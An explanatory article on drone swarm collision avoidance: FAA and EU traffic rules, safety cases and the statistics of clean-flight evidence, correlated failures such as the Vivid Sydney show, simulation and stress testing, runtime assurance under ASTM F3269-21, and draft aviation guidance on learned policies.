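A right-of-way rule works only if both sides agree on who has priority. Suppose a helicopter's transmitter fails without the pilot noticing. The pilot expects the drone to yield, but the drone receives no signal and so has priority under the FAA's proposed rule. Both may then hold their course. The FAA reopened comments for two weeks in January 2026 and asked, among other things, whether these transmitters could warn their users of a fault.

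Neither set of rules specifies how drones within a swarm should coordinate. The FAA will consider proposals for multiple drones case by case, but it leaves the operator to explain its method and supply evidence that the method is safe.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union coordinates drone traffic through U-space, a set of digital services for airspace that member states designate. Its main regulation, 2021/664, took effect in January 2023 and focuses more on planning than on manoeuvres between drones. Before each flight in U-space airspace, an operator must obtain an authorisation from a service provider, which checks that the planned flight doesn't overlap in space and time with one already authorised. If requests with the same priority conflict, the provider gives precedence to the earlier one.

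During the flight, the provider sends the operator information about nearby traffic, and the operator must act on it to avoid a collision. Crewed aircraft that enter U-space airspace without an air traffic control service must make their position known electronically. This shows service providers where those aircraft are, but does not give drones priority. Under the EU's general drone rules, remote pilots must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft.

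Flying a drone beyond the operator's sight normally requires an authorisation based on a risk assessment, which also determines what detect-and-avoid equipment the operation needs. The U-space regulation sets no separation distance for drones within a swarm and no procedure for coordinating their simultaneous manoeuvres.

### A link between a drone and two helicopters

Direct coordination between aircraft could avoid some arguments about priority. On 12 August 2026, the San Bernardino County fire service in California demonstrated a system from the company Ciconia on a FireSparrow Mk10 drone and two Robinson R44 helicopters. AIN's *Ciconia Demonstrates Lightweight Coordination & Collision Avoidance System* (2026) reports that the aircraft flew close to one another and that the system guided a helicopter pilot around the drone. The system can also steer the drone away if a helicopter comes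 too close. It sends data directly between the aircraft, without satellites or a mobile phone network, so it could be useful at remote wildfires.

The three aircraft in the demonstration all carried one company's equipment. It shows that a drone and a crewed helicopter can use a common avoidance system, but a single event can't establish how often the system would fail. The demonstration also doesn't show what would happen if a link dropped, if a helicopter arrived without the equipment, or if a dozen drones had to move aside at the same time.

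## What evidence would show that a swarm is safe enough?

An operator can show more with a safety case than with a single demonstration. A safety case consists of a claim about how safe the swarm is, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two.

The acceptable risk depends on what a collision could harm. Two small Crazyflie drones that collide in a laboratory may break a few propellers, but two delivery drones that collide could fall on a crowd. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), recommends in a paper on AI for a regulators' conference that the effort spent on assurance match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

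### A safety case for a swarm

Suppose an operator claims that 100 drones flying over farmland, in winds of up to 8 m/s, will have at most one collision per ten million flight hours. One hour with all 100 drones in the air counts as 100 flight hours. The drones don't exchange messages. They use CMC, in which each drone keeps its braking path on its own side of the plane halfway between it and each neighbour. The table shows what the operator would have to establish.

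| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption about pending moves |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that follow the rule never collide | Mathematical proof | Every neighbour tests its next move against the same planes |
| Each drone's software carries out the rule | Code checks and bench tests | All neighbours run the same software version |
| Each drone measures its neighbours accurately enough | Flight tests of the sensors | No neighbour accelerates harder than the tracking software allows for |
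| A drone with a fault can stop safely | Simulations and flights with deliberate faults | Neighbours keep its braking path clear |
| Other aircraft stay away from the swarm | Reserved airspace and a lookout | No outside aircraft enters and turns towards a drone |

If every entry in the table is true, no drones collide. The operator therefore has to estimate how often each entry could be false and show that the total collision risk is below the claimed rate.

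The proof assumes that all drones run the same software version, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an update moves the plane between a heavy drone and a light one so that the heavy drone gets 60% of the space between them and the light one gets 40%. If only the heavy drone has the update, it uses 60% while the light drone still uses 50%. With their centres 7 m apart, the two regions overlap by 0.7 m, so the drones could collide. The proof is correct for either version alone but doesn't cover a mixture. A ground station could compare versions before take-off and keep the swarm on the ground if they differ, but it would also need to check any drone that joined later.

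A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test, but it can't show that the assumptions hold. Simulation can test millions of dangerous situations, but only with the wind, sensors and neighbours that the designers modelled. Flight tests also expose the drones to conditions the designers left out. When Phillips and colleagues adapted an existing method to real drones, they found that the original Python program could not compute and check the reachable sets quickly enough. Runtime monitoring tests some of the assumptions during each flight, but it helps only if it detects a problem while the drone still has a safe move.

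### How many clean flights are enough?

Suppose each flight has the same unknown probability *p* of a collision, and the flights are independent. The probability of *n* flights without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, because a higher value would make a clean record even less likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is approximately

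*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 140 clean flights, the bound is therefore about 2% per flight. It would be compatible with a collision in every fiftieth flight.

The same formula works for flight hours. To show a rate of at most one collision in ten million hours, the operator needs about 30 million hours without one. A hundred drones flying day and night would take 34 years to log them. If they had one collision in that time, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the operator would need 47 million hours in total. A software update would restart the count unless the operator could show that it left the collision risk unchanged. To show that the swarm matches the rate for jet airliners, one collision in about 650 million hours, the operator would need almost two billion hours without a collision.

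Flight tests alone therefore can't support such a claim. They can show that a swarm is not very dangerous and check the individual assumptions in the table, many of which take far less data to test. For example, a sensor that measures distance ten times a second produces 36,000 readings an hour, although readings taken close together in time often share an error.

### Why drones in a swarm are not separate trials

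The formula requires independent trials, but drones in a swarm share the same weather, software and radio channel. Suppose 100 drones make 30 clean flights together. Counting these as 3,000 independent drone flights gives a bound of 0.1% per drone flight. But if the main danger is a radio fault that affects the whole swarm, it had only 30 chances to occur, and the bound is about 10% per swarm flight.

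The 140 vehicle flights by Phillips and colleagues included six swarm flights with eight drones each. If each swarm flight counts as one trial, the bound is 39%. The weight of this evidence depends on the type of failure. A loose propeller would probably affect one drone, but a mistake in the collision check would affect all of them.

On 25 May 2026, part of a swarm of about 1,000 drones fell out of formation over Sydney Harbour during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. According to ATSB (2026), Australia's transport accident investigator, 89 hit the water or the ground and were lost. Nelson (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, reported that some landed on marina wharves and that the organisers cancelled the next two nights' shows. Nobody was injured.

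If each drone independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a show with 1,000 drones would lose one on average, and more than ten only about once in 100 million shows. The loss of 89 at once therefore points to a shared cause. Robotics researchers Mejias and Roberts (2026) wrote in June, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The ATSB opened an investigation in May and planned to interview those involved and examine video and telemetry. Its initial notice did not identify a cause.

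Drones in a light show normally follow paths that a central computer planned before take-off, and neither the ATSB nor Mejias and Roberts describe the drones in this show as avoiding one another. The failure therefore provides no evidence for or against the avoidance methods in a decentralised swarm, but it shows why an operator shouldn't count 1,000 drones in one show as 1,000 independent tests.

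### Why a small swarm is a weak test of a large one

Collisions happen between pairs of drones, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drones. A swarm of *N* drones has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight drones form 28 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950.

If each pair of drones has at most a one in a million chance of colliding during a flight, adding up the risks shows that the chance of any collision is at most 28 in a million for eight drones and 4,950 in a million, or about 0.5%, for 100 drones. This limit holds even if the pairs' failures are related. The operator's safety case allows one collision per ten million drone flight hours, which is one collision per 100,000 hours in the air for the swarm of 100. If that allowance is divided equally among all the pairs, each pair can have one collision in 495 million hours.

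Counting every pair can overestimate the collision risk, because most drones in a large swarm are too far apart to collide soon. If each of the 100 drones has six close neighbours, only 300 pairs are close at any moment. But tests with only two drones can underestimate the risk, because they can't reveal conflicts that a third drone causes. The operator therefore needs tests at the planned density, with enough drones that some have neighbours on all sides.

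### Simulating rare encounters

Simulation can supply far more encounters than flight tests. In aviation, analysts use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet, including their speeds, turns, climbs and relative positions. They fit the model to recorded traffic and draw random encounters from it. They simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system, then compare the collision rates.

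The collision rate per hour is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the probability that an encounter ends in a collision. If a drone has 100 close encounters an hour, a rate of one collision in ten million hours means one collision in a billion encounters. Showing this by random sampling would take three billion simulated encounters without a collision. At 0.1 s each, these would take one processor 9.5 years, or 1,000 processors three and a half days.

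A simulator that moves neighbours along recorded paths can miss the main problem in a swarm, because those neighbours don't react to the drone being tested. It would never reveal a reciprocal dance, which requires both drones to react to each other. The simulator therefore has to run every drone's policy at once and include the delays that hide each drone's next move from the others. A new policy also changes which encounters occur, because drones that dodge each other may then meet other drones.

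Designers can save computing time by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, a technique known as importance sampling. Suppose a long radio outage happens in 1 in 10,000 encounters. The simulator includes one in half of its runs, which is 5,000 times too often, so each collision during an outage counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. If 20 of 100,000 runs end in a collision, all during outages, the estimated risk is

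20/100,000 × 1/5,000 = 4 in 100 million encounters

Ordinary sampling would need an average of 25 million runs to produce one such collision. But the estimate depends on the assumed outage rate. If outages actually happen in 1 in 1,000 encounters, the risk is ten times as high.

Designers can also search for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on ACAS X, a search program chooses disturbances such as sensor errors or a neighbour's sudden turn. The program is rewarded for causing a collision and penalised for each unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most probable way to make the system fail. Designers can then correct the fault it finds. But a search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the collision rate, because the program may have missed some.

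### A simple controller that can override a complex one

A designer may not be able to verify a complex planner or neural network in every situation. Runtime assurance makes safety depend less on the planner or network by adding a simpler, verified controller that can take over. Shields and safety filters use a similar idea.

The main aviation standard for this is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026. The standard describes an arrangement with five parts:

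- The complex function is the part that nobody has verified to aviation standards, such as a learned policy.
- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, for example by braking.
- The switch passes control from the complex function to the recovery function when the monitor requires it.

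The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the safety limit. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards a mast and must stay 2 m away from it. The drone brakes at 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 m to stop. The monitor runs every 0.2 s and the drone takes 0.1 s to tilt, so the drone can travel up to 3 m further before it starts to brake. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the mast is about 22 m away.

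If the obstacle is another drone approaching at 10 m/s instead of a mast, and both drones brake in the same way, the monitors have to act at about 41 m. If the other drone keeps flying, braking alone is not enough at any distance, because the other drone will eventually reach the place where the first one stopped. The switching distance therefore depends on an assumption about the other drone's next moves, even if the monitor and the braking controller work perfectly.

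ASTM wrote the standard with a single runtime assurance system in mind. Designers may also apply it to several systems if those systems don't compete to control the same output. Two drones meet this condition because each controls its own motors, but their recovery manoeuvres could still conflict. If the lower drone's recovery function makes it climb while the upper drone's makes it hover, they collide. The designer therefore has to choose recovery manoeuvres that are safe in every combination.

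Under the standard, a designer can upgrade the complex function after the first approval with few changes to that approval. In a swarm, this works only if safety doesn't depend on what the neighbours' complex functions do. CMC comes close, because a drone may use any route planner as long as its next move passes the braking test. The safety case then depends on all drones having the same braking test and manoeuvre.

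The safety evidence must also cover the monitor. NASA warns in its guidance on runtime assurance that the scheme must be trusted before anyone deploys it. ASTM requires the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function to meet an assurance level set by a safety assessment. They must also avoid too many false alarms, since constant braking would make the swarm useless. In one comparison by Phillips and colleagues, two drones' reachable sets overlapped when calculated in 1 ms, but not when calculated more precisely in 50 ms.

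Monitoring also has to lead to action. On 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones for a light show at Docklands in Melbourne. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reports that the pilot soon noticed several drones out of position and the ground station displayed multiple errors, but the swarm still started moving towards the show area automatically. A runtime assurance system would respond to such errors with a recovery manoeuvre, without waiting for the pilot.

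The recovery manoeuvre must also be safe for the rest of the swarm. SBS's *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* describes drones dropping out of a double helix, a formation in which some drones fly above others. A drone that descends vertically to land could hit one below. Mejias and Roberts argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and say far less about what an aircraft should do after one.

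### Guidance on learned policies in late 2026

Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because training sets its internal values and no single value corresponds to a requirement such as "keep 2 m away". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, based partly on meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. Regulators and standards bodies have since drafted several documents, but few cover reinforcement learning, which produced the learned swarm policies described earlier.

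SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the most detailed standard, which the two aviation standards bodies are writing jointly. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
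|---|---|---|
| ASTM's F3269-21 | Published in 2021 | Allowed as a complex function under a verified monitor |
| SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Left for a second issue |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | To follow later |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Included |

The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and this issue will not cover levels A and B. A collision avoidance function for drones over a crowd might need one of those two levels. EUROCAE plans to report by the end of June 2027 on what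 reinforcement learning would require.

Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA, the Concept Paper also explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent, as in an autonomous swarm. But the paper is draft guidance, so a designer can't yet rely on it as an accepted way to show that a learned policy is safe.

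US research has reached a similar point. A 2024 NASA report lists evidence for approving learned components in aircraft, but focuses on fixed neural networks trained by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, examines runtime assurance and still calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

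The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing. A swarm policy that stops training before take-off is learned AI. Drones that kept training in flight would be harder to prove safe, because each drone's policy could change while the others relied on its old behaviour.

EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how they will detect falling performance after deployment. Counting collisions is a slow way to detect this, because even a badly performing swarm may fly for many hours without one. Drones can instead record how often the assumptions in their safety case fail. In Kondo and colleagues' flights over a mesh network, for example, a log of message delays would have shown within minutes that the drones often didn't wait long enough for messages to arrive.
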